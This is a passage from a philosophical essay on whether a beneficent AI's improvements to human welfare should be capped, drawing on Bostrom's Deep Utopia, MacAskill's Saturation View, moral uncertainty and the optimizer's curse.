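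A pause could also make people worse at reflecting. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, warns that restricting physical progress could undermine rationality and moral progress. Mill would have expected this, since he thought people learn what is good partly by trying different ways of living, and a society that had suspended new ones would have only old experience to discuss.

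These objections are strongest against a reflection that lasts for centuries and halts most change. Hanson allows that people might slow a few kinds of change for a limited time to think about an especially important decision. A pause of a few years before launching a superintelligence, or a temporary cap on certain uses of a beneficent AI, could qualify. But Hanson's first point also counts against step-by-step improvement. If small choices add up to something nobody can reverse, people who approve each step may never get a chance to decide whether they want the overall result.

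### Improving what is near

Popper also objected that the more distant an ideal is, the harder it is to tell whether a step leads towards it or away from it. If people will probably miss the best future whatever they do, they may do better to make reliable improvements to the world they have.

Goldstein and Salib argue against viatopia with a hypothetical choice. A small group with good morals could try to seize power, with a 20 percent chance of bringing about a society worth 50 percent of the best possible. Or people could keep markets and democracy and be certain of 45 percent. If a failed seizure is worth nothing, the first plan has an expected value of 10 percent, and it would need a 90 percent chance of success to match the second. Yet only the first plan has any chance of reaching viatopia.

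MacAskill's definition doesn't commit him to the seizure, because it describes what a viatopia is without requiring people to maximize the chance of reaching one whatever the risk. He also told Wiblin that he strongly favours distributing power, since a single ruler would probably have the wrong values and few people to challenge them. Still, the example is a good warning against treating the 50 percent line as a target. A society at 49 percent is almost as good as one at 50, so designers should not gamble with it to gain the last point.

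Improving what is near has limits. Small improvements can lead to a local peak, where any further small change makes society worse even though much better societies are possible. Improvements also become harder to identify as life gets better. Popper thought people could agree about misery because they know it from experience, whereas new kinds of happiness are theoretical. An AI that had ended disease and poverty would have solved most of the problems people agree on. To judge whether its next step was an improvement, people would need some idea of what a better life would contain.

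## What life far above today's best would contain

Nearly everyone agrees that the world would be better without childhood leukaemia. In a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom observes that people readily welcome one such improvement but often lose their enthusiasm when they imagine a great many at once. He compares this to plastic surgery, where removing a large wart probably improves a face but a patient who keeps having more work done may end up looking worse. If very good lives would disappoint the people who lived them, a cap might spare people that disappointment rather than deprive them of a benefit.

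Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, supposes that people have developed superintelligence safely and use it well, and asks what they would then do all day. The book is written as a week of lectures by an older Bostrom, and the last one ends before he can reveal the meaning of life. It explores possibilities more than it defends a thesis, but few other works examine so closely what a cap on a beneficent AI would prevent.

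### Five kinds of utopia

Bostrom classifies utopias by how much they would change human life. Most traditional ones are relatively shallow. People in them still fall ill and run short of things, but they share the burdens more fairly.

| Kind of utopia | What is different | What people might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and culture | Laws and customs are wise and fair | Very little |
| Post-scarcity | Everyone has plenty of material goods | Hardships to overcome |
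| Post-work | Machines do nearly all paid work | Earning a living, having a career |
| Post-instrumental | People have almost no practical need to do anything | Being needed, making a difference |
| Plastic | People can reshape their bodies and minds at will | A fixed nature that gives their wishes some shape |

Medieval peasants dreamed of the Land of Cockaigne, which Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* describes as a place where the walls were made of sausages and the sky rained cheese. By that standard, many people with full refrigerators already live in utopia, but they don't seem to feel that they do. In the running example, an AI that stopped at a welfare of 70 would probably produce the second or third kind of utopia. A life at 500, if it is possible at all, would have to be of the fourth or fifth kind.

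### Losing work and losing the point of effort

Bostrom calls the loss of paid work *shallow redundancy*. He thinks people could cope with it by developing a culture of leisure, in which schools taught children to enjoy art, nature, sport and conversation instead of preparing them for jobs. People would have to change their habits, though. John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that rising productivity would leave people with almost no need to work, but Bostrom estimates that working hours have fallen by only about a quarter. People took most of the gains as extra consumption, some of it competitive. Two billionaires can't both own the biggest yacht, however rich they become. People in utopia might therefore go on wanting more, but they couldn't get it by working if machines did every job better and more cheaply.

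Someone who loses a job can still get fit, learn Spanish or bring up children. *Deep redundancy* would remove the practical point of these too. Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia* mentions two of the book's examples: tiny robots that condition people's muscles while they sleep, and an AI that edits new skills directly into their brains. An AI might be so good at raising children that parents would slightly harm them by doing any of it themselves. The *purpose problem* is how people's lives could have a purpose when nothing they do is needed. Bostrom compares practical needs to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft parts together, and wonders what would give a life its shape without those needs.

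The idea that people flourish by working at things that matter supports the case for capping a beneficent AI to protect striving. If the idea is right, an AI that leaves people nothing to work at has harmed them, even if it makes their days pleasant.

But a cap at the comfortable level of 70 is too high to prevent much of that harm. An AI that has ended disease and poverty has already replaced doctors and aid workers, whose jobs are among the most meaningful people have. To preserve such work, designers would have to set the cap far lower and leave some diseases uncured. With the cap at 70, people would still suffer much of the loss of purpose, without the new experiences and abilities that Bostrom hopes would make up for it.

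### What Bostrom thinks would survive

Bostrom replies to the purpose problem with what he calls "five rings of defence". They are pleasure, rich experience, activity done for its own sake, artificial purpose, and ties to other people and their traditions.

Pleasure is the simplest good such a life could contain. Bostrom thinks people dismiss it too quickly because they picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* instead describes a walk through the woods at sunrise with the joy you felt at the birth of your first child. Bostrom says pleasure might be the most important single good. It is a strong answer to the worry that people in utopia would be miserable, but it doesn't address the concern of someone who values striving. The reviewer Chace recounts Bostrom's example of Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who has rewired his brain to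 delight in carving chair legs and has finished hundreds of thousands of them. Peer is never bored, but his life is still boring, and he can't fix that by adjusting how he feels.

Peer's trouble is partly that he takes pleasure in so little. Bostrom would therefore add what he calls experience texture. People would enjoy something worth enjoying, such as a beautiful landscape or a deep truth, with minds able to take in far more of it than ours can. Most of us don't think a scholar who spends a lifetime reading great books has wasted it, even if the scholar never writes one. This is a good reply to anyone who fears an empty life, but a weaker one to someone who thinks people should make things, because the scholar only appreciates what others have made.

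People do some things for their own sake. A machine that crosses a room faster than a dancer takes nothing away from the dance. If such activities have value in themselves, a post-instrumental world preserves that value and gives people more time for them. But few activities are done purely for their own sake. Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, notes that much of what we consider valuable in itself becomes less appealing once our presence no longer helps. People who enjoy cooking for friends would probably enjoy it less if everyone at the table would rather have eaten something else.

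Relationships with other people may be the best source of purpose in such a life, because sometimes it matters who does a thing. A best man who asks an AI to write his speech may deliver a better speech and still let down the couple, who wanted to know what *he* thought of them. A robot also can't keep a religious fast for you. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom says that relationships are one of the likelier sources of purpose to remain. Even if a robot could replace a parent without the child noticing, the child would lose the relationship with that parent.

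This defence is strong as long as people keep wanting each other's company, but they may stop. A friend of Bostrom's interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, still prefers to discuss her problems with him rather than with an AI, but she said she could no longer say the same of all her friends. Bostrom isn't sure that spending time with artificial companions would be bad, and suspects that some of our dislike of the idea comes from how we grew up.

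He also suspects that people would notice reasons for acting that urgent needs now drown out. They might care more about honouring their ancestors, or about giving their lives a beautiful shape. He calls these "quiet values". The idea is hopeful but hard to test, because nobody has yet lived without urgent needs. Retired people with good pensions might offer some weak evidence, though they still have to look after their health and know that their time is short.

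### Games, and limits that people accept

Artificial purpose is the most direct defence of utopia to offer people who value striving. A golfer has no practical need to get a ball into 18 holes, and could carry it there by hand. By agreeing to use only a club, the golfer creates a challenge. People in utopia could likewise adopt goals that rule out help from the AI.

Bernard Suits developed this idea in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his fuller definition, a game has a goal that can be described without reference to the game, such as a ball being in a hole. Its rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal, and its players accept the rules because they make the activity possible. Suits then imagined a utopia in which machines provide everything people need, and argued that people there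 would be left with playing games. A man who missed carpentry could still build houses, but he would be playing a game because nobody needed them.

John Danaher builds on Suits in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He welcomes the end of paid work, because he thinks many jobs are bad for the people who do them, but he worries that automation in the rest of life could sever the link between what people do and what happens in the world. He considers two remedies. People could merge with machines to keep up, or they could give up trying to be useful and turn to games and virtual worlds. He has more hope for the second. People there show real skill, courage and friendship, even in pursuing trivial prizes.

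The Astral Codex Ten reviewer doubts that sport would stay interesting. If a computer could work out from your genes and training exactly how much you will lift in two years, competitions would hold few surprises. If people could also choose their bodies, athletes would spend much of their effort arguing about which advantages were fair. These are strong objections to sport as a spectacle but weaker objections to striving, because you would still have to do the training for the forecast to come true. Chess players still study openings, although they have long known that they will never beat the best programs.

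Another complaint is that games are too safe. Climbing Everest might mean less if an AI stood ready to rescue you from every crevasse. Bostrom briefly suggests "utopia-free zones", where no such help is available, and this is the reviewer's favorite idea in the book. These zones raise the problem of what to do if a dying climber shouts that it was all a mistake. Visitors might agree on a safe word beforehand, though some might insist on having none.

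In *High Challenge* (2008), part of his series of essays on "fun theory", Yudkowsky mocks the idea that people always want things to be easier. If they did, game designers should keep simplifying their games until players only had to stare at a screen showing "YOU WIN". He concludes that a good future would give people better challenges rather than fewer.

A level cap would leave people some real needs to meet, and someone might argue that only real need makes a challenge serious. If the AI refuses to cure a disease, a researcher who cures it saves lives. But the disease survives only because the designers wouldn't let the AI treat it. Like the inventor of golf, they have created an unnecessary obstacle, but they have imposed it on patients who never agreed to it.

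Suits anticipated something like this near the end of his book, where some of the people in utopia decide that a life of mere games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than the ones computers make and that old scientific problems need solving again, and they outlaw the computers. Eventually everybody believes the work is necessary. These people have imposed a cap on themselves, and it satisfies them because they have forgotten why they imposed it.

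### Whether other goods can replace purpose

Bostrom admits that lives in utopia might lack some meaning. He relies partly on Thaddeus Metz's theory. On that theory, as Hammerton explains it, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. People whom machines had made entirely redundant would not meet this condition. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good that exists, which people could do better in utopia than they can now. He offers his own theory, on which this could be enough. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but notes that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals.

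Hammerton's more serious complaint is that Bostrom suggests pleasure and beauty might compensate for lost meaning without saying how to weigh them. The method of weighing can determine whether utopia is better than life today. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a life today scores 5 for pleasure and 10 for purpose, and a life in utopia scores 50 and 1. If the value of a life is the sum of the two scores, utopia raises it from 15 to 51. If it is the product, both lives are worth 50, and utopia is no improvement. A life with no purpose would then be worth zero, however much pleasure it contained.

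A defender of the cap needs something like the product of pleasure and purpose, but the product has awkward results. It implies that a life with great purpose and no pleasure is worth nothing, which many people would deny of someone who gave up every comfort to free a country. It also gives designers a reason to provide more pleasure to anyone who keeps a little purpose, since each extra unit still adds value. The sum seems closer to how we judge actual lives, but perhaps only because nobody has yet had to judge a life with so much of one good and so little of the other.

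All of this assumes that people in utopia would mind the lack of purpose as much as we do. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that the book asks how people much like Bostrom, academics in rich Western countries, would like to live for eons. People in many past societies cared far more about honour or countless descendants, and would find little in the book satisfying. Hanson expects future values to be at least as strange to us. If he is right, a permanent cap meant to protect striving would hold people to one culture's idea of a good life long after they stopped sharing it.

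His point doesn't show that the change would be an improvement. People who grew up with an AI that did everything for them might be indifferent to achievement because they had never known any, and their contentment would then be poor evidence that they had lost nothing. Neither today's values nor the values people happen to have after the AI has influenced them should settle the matter for good.

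### The space heater that inherited a fortune

*Deep Utopia* includes a story about ThermoRex, a cheap domestic space heater. Its owner, the richest man in the world, thinks the heater has made his life better while the people around him have been ungracious, so he leaves his whole fortune to a foundation for its benefit. The trustees have hundreds of billions of dollars to spend on something that has no wishes. They give it an AI. The heater learns to speak, becomes a celebrity, and gradually turns into a superintelligent being, conscious and possibly divine.

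The trustees have surely created something that can have a wonderful life, but it is much less clear that they have benefited the heater. A heater has no welfare to improve, and the resulting being shares nothing with it except perhaps a metal case and a name. The heater might have benefited just as little if the trustees had spent the money on a superintelligence with no heater attached.

Unlike heaters, people already have welfare and want things for themselves, but a beneficent AI could end up in a position like the trustees'. Once everyone is healthy, rich and content, the AI may have to change people to make their lives much better, because a human brain can probably hold only so much joy or understanding. Davis expects that anyone who lived to see a plastic utopia would want to be changed, and that most of its inhabitants would not stay human for long. If the beings at 500 are no longer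 the people who were at 70, the AI has replaced those people instead of helping them.

Whether the person who gets such a life is still the same person hardly matters on the total view, which counts welfare equally whoever has it, but it matters a great deal to the people concerned. In Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia*, reposted on the blog Qualia Computing, a posthuman introduces itself to a present-day human as one of that person's possible futures. It hopes to become a later phase of that person, as a flower is a later phase of a seed. Every baby goes through a similar change, and we don't usually think that growing up replaces the child with someone else.

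Whether a change benefits the person who goes through it might then be a matter of degree. Suppose the later being is so different that its welfare counts for the person now at only a fraction of its full value. Moving from 70 to 500 would still be better for that person if the fraction were above 14 percent (70/500). The fraction would presumably be well above that for someone who kept their memories, friends and deepest concerns. It might be close to zero if the later being had no interest in the person's children and couldn't remember why it once had.

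So ThermoRex gives defenders of a level cap a more principled place to set it, which is the best life people can have while remaining recognizably themselves. But that level is probably far above 70, and it would vary from person to person, since some people would gladly become very different while others would feel that they had died if they stopped enjoying football.

The story ends by considering what would have happened if the heater, soon after receiving its AI, had asked the trustees to disconnect the AI so that it could go back to being a heater. Agreeing would destroy the only being that had ever made a request, while refusing would force a grander life on someone who had turned it down. The trustees would face this problem because they changed their beneficiary before asking it, though they had little choice, since a heater can't answer questions. People can answer, so a benefactor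 could ask them before altering them.

### Stopping, changing course or letting people choose

One possible response to the purpose problem is that the AI should stop improving people's lives beyond some level. This is the only response that directly supports a level cap. It requires that lives above the level be worse on the whole for nearly everyone, in a way that people couldn't avoid by declining the help, so the risk that some people will feel useless isn't enough to justify it.

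Greenberg's friend comes close to being such a case. He can refuse to confide in an AI, but he can't make his friends keep needing him if they have found a better listener. Being needed depends on what other people have available, so perhaps only a limit that binds everyone could protect it. But such a limit would be unkind to his friends, who would get worse advice so that he could feel useful. People who want to depend on each other could agree to do without the AI, but that wouldn't give them the right to restrict outsiders, who may be lonely and have nobody else to talk to.

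Another possible conclusion is that the AI should improve different things. Bostrom thinks that ending the suffering in human and animal lives might be reason enough to want utopia, even without added positive goods. The AI could cure migraines, which hardly anyone needs in order to have a purpose, and still leave the wedding speech to the best man. In *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009), another essay on fun theory, Yudkowsky worries that perfect artificial partners would take men and women out of each other's lives. He would prefer to help them become a little better at making each other happy. This would restrict the AI in some ways without limiting how good a marriage could become.

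The remaining possibility is to let people decide for themselves. Danaher combines Suits's games with the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that people should be free to found, join and leave communities that live very differently. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer likewise imagines an archipelago of places that are utopian to different degrees, including an Amish-like community that goes hungry if its corn fails. People could also choose their own pace. Bostrom told Bi that someone expecting a very long life might not want to learn the answer to every mystery at once, and might save some up, like bottles of a rare champagne. That person would enjoy a pace cap, but this is no reason to slow down a neighbour who wants the answers today.

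Letting people choose looks like the best of these conclusions, and it allows for as much striving as anyone wants. It may still justify a temporary cap on changes to people's minds, if they need time to learn what they would be agreeing to. Letting people choose is also hard to apply to children. A child born among the future Amish has not chosen to depend on the corn, and the AI could hardly let that child starve to give the parents' work a point. But if the AI promised to step in for the children, their survival would no longer depend on their parents' farming.

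## Whether more improvement keeps adding value

An AI could keep raising people's welfare long after further gains had stopped mattering much. A level cap would then have a small opportunity cost, even if it kept welfare far below what the AI could provide. The earlier example excluded this possibility because value was linear, so every extra point of welfare added the same amount.

### Four curves for the same climb

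If value is logarithmic in welfare instead, each doubling of welfare adds the same value, so going from 50 to 100 adds as much as going from 250 to 500. Value might also be bounded. On the curve 1 − e^(−*w*/50), where *w* is welfare, value approaches a ceiling of 1, reaching 63 percent of it when welfare is 50 and 98 percent when welfare is 200.

The table shows how much of the attainable gain, from 50 to 500, people would get under a cap at 70 and under a cap at 200.

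| Curve | Cap at 70 | Cap at 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4% | 33% |
| Logarithmic | 15% | 60% |
| Bounded, 1 − e^(−*w*/50) | 33% | 95% |
| Bounded but slower, 1 − e^(−*w*/500) | 7% | 44% |

The position of the cap matters as much as the shape of the curve. A cap at 200 on the linear curve and a cap at 70 on the first bounded curve both keep a third of the gain. The last row shows that a distant ceiling on value adds little to the case for a cap.

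The first bounded curve also lowers how much risk is worth taking. On the linear curve, the cap at 70 was better than a leap to 500 only if the risk of permanent ruin exceeded 86 percent. On the bounded curve, that threshold falls to 25 percent, and for a cap at 200 it is about 2 percent. Someone confident in this curve would have a good case for a generous level cap.

### The case that abundance is nearly the best

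Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025) defines value in terms of gambles. This gives a clear meaning to the question of how much value welfare has, even if welfare already measures how good a life is. On this definition, the best achievable future is more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and near-term extinction would be better than getting the other future for certain.

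They call a moral view *easygoing* if it counts a wide range of futures as close in value to the best, and *fussy* if it counts only a narrow range. To test our intuitions, they describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and people and animals suffer very little. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, compares a guarantee of this world with a 10 percent chance of a truly best future and a 90 percent chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Intuitively, the guarantee seems far better. If so, the best future is less than ten times as good as the common-sense utopia.

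There are good reasons to hold the easygoing view. Such a world contains nearly everything people now hope for, and it would be strange to tell the people in it that their civilization had failed. But we may be reluctant to gamble partly because we think it is wrong to risk killing everyone, and that is little evidence of how good the best future would be. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that someone might consider a gamble more valuable and still think it wrong to take.

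The easygoing view also doesn't support a cap at 70. People at 70 are only reasonably content, while people in the common-sense utopia are wonderfully happy. An easygoing designer would have to set the cap high enough to allow that happiness, perhaps at 200 or above.

### How a good world could miss most of its value

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the easygoing view. They point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with terrible moral flaws, such as slavery, which often weren't obvious even to the victims. Many people think today's societies have such flaws too, though they disagree about what they are. Some would name the tens of billions of animals that live miserably on factory farms each year, and others abortion, the loss of religious faith or extreme inequality.

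A rich and free society could make mistakes of this kind without anyone feeling discontented. For example, it might fill the future with machines that feel constant bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or freedom. Nearly all the value would be lost if a good life needs those things. But if only feelings matter, a society that chose friendship and knowledge instead would have wasted most of its resources.

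A single flaw could do so much damage if the value of a future is the product of several factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of someone who would have the best life available today if not for chronic pain. That person's wellbeing may be much closer to average than to the best. Their toy model multiplies five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The factors average 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of the others scores 0.48.

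In this model, a cap on one factor limits the value of the whole. If an AI perfected health, safety, friendship and freedom but held achievement at 0.2, that value could not exceed 0.2. A designer who thinks of value this way should worry more about which goods the cap limits than about the average level of welfare.

However, the model's result that good futures are scarce depends on assuming that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to get one right would probably do well on others too, and if all five were at 0.9, the product would be 0.59. Multiplication can also give too low a value, as it did for pleasure and purpose.

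### Where a ceiling could come from

Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask how the best achievable value grows with the resources people control. If it grows linearly, a civilization needs nearly all the resources it could reach to come close to the best possible outcome. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. Like the argument from astronomical waste, this counts mainly against limits on population.

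Their other argument, which bears directly on level caps, is that on a linear view people also have to use resources in almost exactly the best way, because the best experiences may be far better than merely good ones that use the same resources. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that he meant it literally, but they cite a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Intensity isn't the same as value, and human memories are weak evidence about minds nobody has built. Still, if far better experiences are possible and could last, a life of reasonable contentment would be a very poor use of an AI's powers.

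Linear views have a serious problem with small probabilities. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9 percent chance of ten years. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by another 0.1 percent, and each one looks like an improvement. After 50,000 swaps, the person dies that night, holding a ticket for an unimaginably long life that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

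If the value of a life is bounded, the person has a reason to stop, because once the promised life is nearly as good as any life could be, a longer one isn't worth even a slight extra risk. But if the value of the whole universe is also bounded, how much good we can do depends on what happens elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could have only trivial value because a lot of good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago.

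Moorhouse and MacAskill think such a view would be linear in practice. The universe is so large that everything humans could do would move its total value along a tiny, almost straight part of the curve. A view is easygoing only if the ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough for people to come near it.

Even then, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Let *v* be the bounded curve, *g* the amount of good and *b* the amount of bad. If the view scores them separately, as *v*(*g*) + *v*(−*b*), a little misery can greatly reduce the value of an enormous civilization. Suppose one happy solar system gets more than halfway to the ceiling. In a civilization of 10²² stars, one star system's worth of misery would then take the bad side more than halfway to an equally distant floor, and the total could not reach half the maximum value.

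If the view instead subtracts bad from good first, as *v*(*g* − *b*), it is easygoing. But then a future with a million galaxies of misery, enough galaxies of joy to balance them, and one more happy solar system would count as mostly great, which most people would find hard to believe.

Scoring good and bad separately gives limited support to a cap. Once an AI had made most people happy, little value would be lost if it stopped making them happier but kept relieving the remaining misery. But a great deal would be lost if it stopped helping altogether because average welfare had reached 70 while some people were still in agony.

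Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are probably wrong, since few bounded views are easygoing and those few have strange implications. This is a good but not decisive reason to doubt the easygoing view, because the linear view has strange implications too. Someone may reasonably be more confident that the common-sense utopia is nearly ideal than that any of these formulas is correct.

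Fussiness also doesn't show that removing a cap would achieve most of the missing value. If the best futures are a narrow target, an uncapped AI could easily miss them too. The opportunity cost depends on what people would get without the cap, which may be far less than the best they could have had.

### More of the same and something new

MacAskill has since proposed that there is a separate limit to how much value each kind of good experience can add. He presents this view in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that grew out of work with Christian Tarsney.

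He begins with two worlds of equal size. In one, people lead very good lives that differ enormously from one another. In the other, everyone is an exact copy of the happiest person in the first. The varied world seems better, but two common principles imply the opposite. Raising everyone in the varied world to the level of the happiest person would improve it, because some people would gain and nobody would lose. The resulting world would have the same number of people at the same level as the world of copies, so if only welfare levels matter, the two are equally good. The world of copies must therefore be better than the original varied one.

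To avoid this, MacAskill sorts experiences by type, with similar types close together as on a colour wheel. Each good experience adds its welfare to its own region of the wheel and to nearby ones. A concave, bounded function then turns the total in each region into value, so each addition counts for less as the region fills up. The value of the world is the sum over all regions, minus a similar sum for bad experiences.

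His toy version has nine types of experience in a three-by-three grid, with barely good or barely bad experiences in the middle square. Any other experience divides its welfare equally among its own square and the adjacent ones, including diagonals. A square that receives a total of *x* is worth *x*/(*x* + 1). An experience in the middle of an edge shares its welfare among six squares, so a world of only its copies would always be worth less than 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

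Suppose one edge type already has 54 units of welfare. Its six squares receive 9 units each, and the world is worth 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. Another 54 units of the same type would add only about 0.3, while 54 units of the opposite edge's type would add about 2.8, about ten times as much.

The value of adding more of the same therefore levels off, while new kinds of good life keep adding value until they too become common. But this is a weak argument for a level cap. In the version MacAskill prefers, the levelling off hardly matters until there are perhaps trillions of trillions of trillions of near-copies. As he explains in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, two blissful clones are much better than one. For the eight billion people alive now, raising everyone from 70 to 500 would be worth nearly as much as it would be on the total view.

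A low cap might also rule out whole kinds of experience. MacAskill thinks that creative insight, for instance, can't exist in a form that is barely worth having. If some kinds of life are possible only well above 70, the cap would permanently prevent them. The view supports a limit on repetition better than it supports a cap. Under such a limit, an AI that had already created vast numbers of similar happy minds would turn to something different.

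The view is also fussy. In his replies, MacAskill points out that a future full of joyful and widely varied human lives could still miss most of the possible value if it included no lives like those that AIs or other non-human minds might lead.

### Whether variety benefits anyone

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from the identical best lives to the varied ones makes some people worse off and nobody better off. *The Reified Referent*, an essay posted online, illustrates the problem with an example of two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In the first world, one person has a foot massage and the other has a wonderful meal. In the second, both have the meal. Everyone enjoys themselves equally in both worlds, but the first is better on the Saturation View.

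MacAskill replies that he is making a claim about the world as a whole, like the claim that art or nature has value in itself. He also asks whether you would want to spend an extremely long life repeating its best moment. Most of us would prefer a variety of wonderful experiences, even if we could never get bored, and he thinks we should want the same for the world.

The comparison is appealing but imperfect, because a person who chooses a varied life experiences all of it, while no one in the sealed rooms experiences what happens in the others. His reply is most convincing to those who already think the boundaries between people have little moral importance. Thornley's objection remains strong for a benefactor meant to help particular people, since it would be unkind to refuse someone's request for a pleasure because trillions of others had already enjoyed it.

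MacAskill noticed a related difficulty. If the view counted whole lives, an AI might have to help people with unusual lives before worse-off people with ordinary ones. This is a major reason he prefers to count experiences.

### Who could draw the map

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that no theorist could draw MacAskill's map of experiences in advance. The essay draws partly on Mill's case for trying out different lives, and concludes that variety matters as a means of discovery, not for its own sake. A map drawn in advance can only reflect what its author already believes, and MacAskill openly says that he chose the structure to produce the verdicts he finds plausible.

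This is a strong objection to giving an AI such a map and telling it to fill in the dark regions. It is a weaker objection to MacAskill's more basic claim that a varied world is better, because that claim doesn't depend on a map. Cosmos Institute also accepts that some futures are much better than others, and disagrees only about how people should find out which ones. An AI could encourage variety without a map by helping people try the lives they want to try.

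The criticism applies at least as strongly to a permanent level cap. A designer who decides that nothing above 70 is worth having is also judging lives that nobody has lived. If experience is the only way to learn what is valuable, a permanent cap would stop people from finding out whether the designer was right.

### The trouble with suffering

MacAskill regards the Saturation View's treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against it. If the badness of suffering also levels off, then in a world that already contains enough suffering, adding a trillion more tortured lives of a similar kind would make things hardly any worse. Adding them together with one barely happy life could even count as an improvement. MacAskill calls this "cheap suffering".

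He could instead let suffering add up without limit while happiness levels off. But then a tiny chance of a large enough amount of suffering would outweigh a near-certain utopia. He could also make the floor extremely low, so that additional suffering counts for little only among astronomical numbers of near-copies. This makes the problem rarer, but the implication is still terrible. Until someone finds a better answer, designers have good reason not to let an AI treat anyone's pain as less important because others have already suffered in the same way.

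### When the views disagree about the stakes

A designer will probably remain unsure which curve is right, so the obvious response is to average them. Suppose the linear, logarithmic and first bounded curves are equally likely, and that going from 50 to 500 adds the same total value on each. On average, a cap at 70 then keeps 17 percent of that value, and a cap at 200 keeps 63 percent.

The assumption that the whole climb is worth the same on each curve is hard to justify. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example from astronomy. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. If every moral view must agree on the value of the best achievable future, this discovery should have cut the linear view's influence on ordinary choices to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd.

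It may be more natural to assume that the curves agree about the value of the next small improvement to lives like ours. If a small step up from 50 has the same value on every curve, the cap at 70 keeps 9 percent of the average gain and the cap at 200 keeps 43 percent, because far more value is now at stake on the linear curve. If the AI could take people to 5,000 instead of 500, the cap at 200 would keep 5 percent. The linear view would then largely determine the decision, even though the designer gave it only a one-in-three chance of being right.

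The same thing happens with the number of lives. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that as more lives are at stake, averaging across moral views increasingly favours the total view and its close relatives, even for someone who thinks those views are probably wrong. Beckstead and Thomas reach the more extreme result that people who treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and maximize expected value must keep giving up safer gains for tiny chances of enormous ones if they have any confidence at all in an unbounded view.

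If designers act only on the view that seems most likely to be true, one who is 51 percent confident in the bounded curve will ignore a 49 percent chance that the cap gives up nearly all the possible value. It seems better to give the linear view some weight without letting it dominate merely because its numbers are larger, though there is no agreed method for doing so.

Uncertainty can also favour caution, because on some views terrible futures are far worse than wonderful ones are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option, which has a 90 percent chance of the common-sense utopia, with an ambitious one, which has a 70 percent chance of a near-best future and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. One way of averaging the views makes the ambitious option far worse than extinction, another makes the two options almost equally good, and a third strongly favours the ambitious one.

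The loss from a temporary cap depends much less on which curve is right. Holding people at 70 for 20 years out of 1,000 loses about 1.7 percent of the total value on the linear curve and 0.5 percent on the first bounded curve. A permanent cap at 70 loses 86 percent on the linear curve and 25 percent on the bounded one. A designer who can't choose between the curves therefore has a much stronger reason to avoid a permanent cap than a short one.

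## How a benefactor with a flawed target goes wrong

The calculations so far assume that an AI aiming for a welfare of 500 would deliver it. In practice it would pursue a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people value, and every proxy is probably wrong somewhere. Optimizing harder for a flawed proxy makes the result worse for some flaws but not for others, though defenders of caps often argue that it does so in general.

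### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect some disappointment, because its estimate is often highest partly by luck. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever trusts it will be disappointed by that much on average.

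The effect weakens when one option is clearly better. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) found that if the true values are one point apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, more than twice the figure they first published. Even so, the chooser picks the best option 73 percent of the time.

Disappointment doesn't mean that it was a mistake to search for the best option. Suppose an AI compares plans whose true values follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that its errors independently follow the same curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for such cases. If the errors average zero, then

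expected true value = average value + (estimate − average value) × variance of values / (variance of values + variance of errors).

Here the variances of true value and estimation error are equal, so on average half of any high estimate is error. The best-looking of 10 plans has an average estimate of 2.18 and is worth 1.09 on average. The best-looking of 100 has an average estimate of 3.55 and is worth 1.77. Considering more plans widens the gap between estimate and actual value, but it still leaves people better off.

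Smith and Winkler recommend correcting each estimate by moving it towards what was plausible beforehand, with less reliable estimates moved further. Suppose the AI rates a familiar plan at 3, with a typical error of 1, and an exotic plan at 4, with a typical error of 2. The corrected values are 1.5 and 0.8, so the AI should choose the familiar plan. The correction makes the AI cautious about strange proposals without capping what it may achieve.

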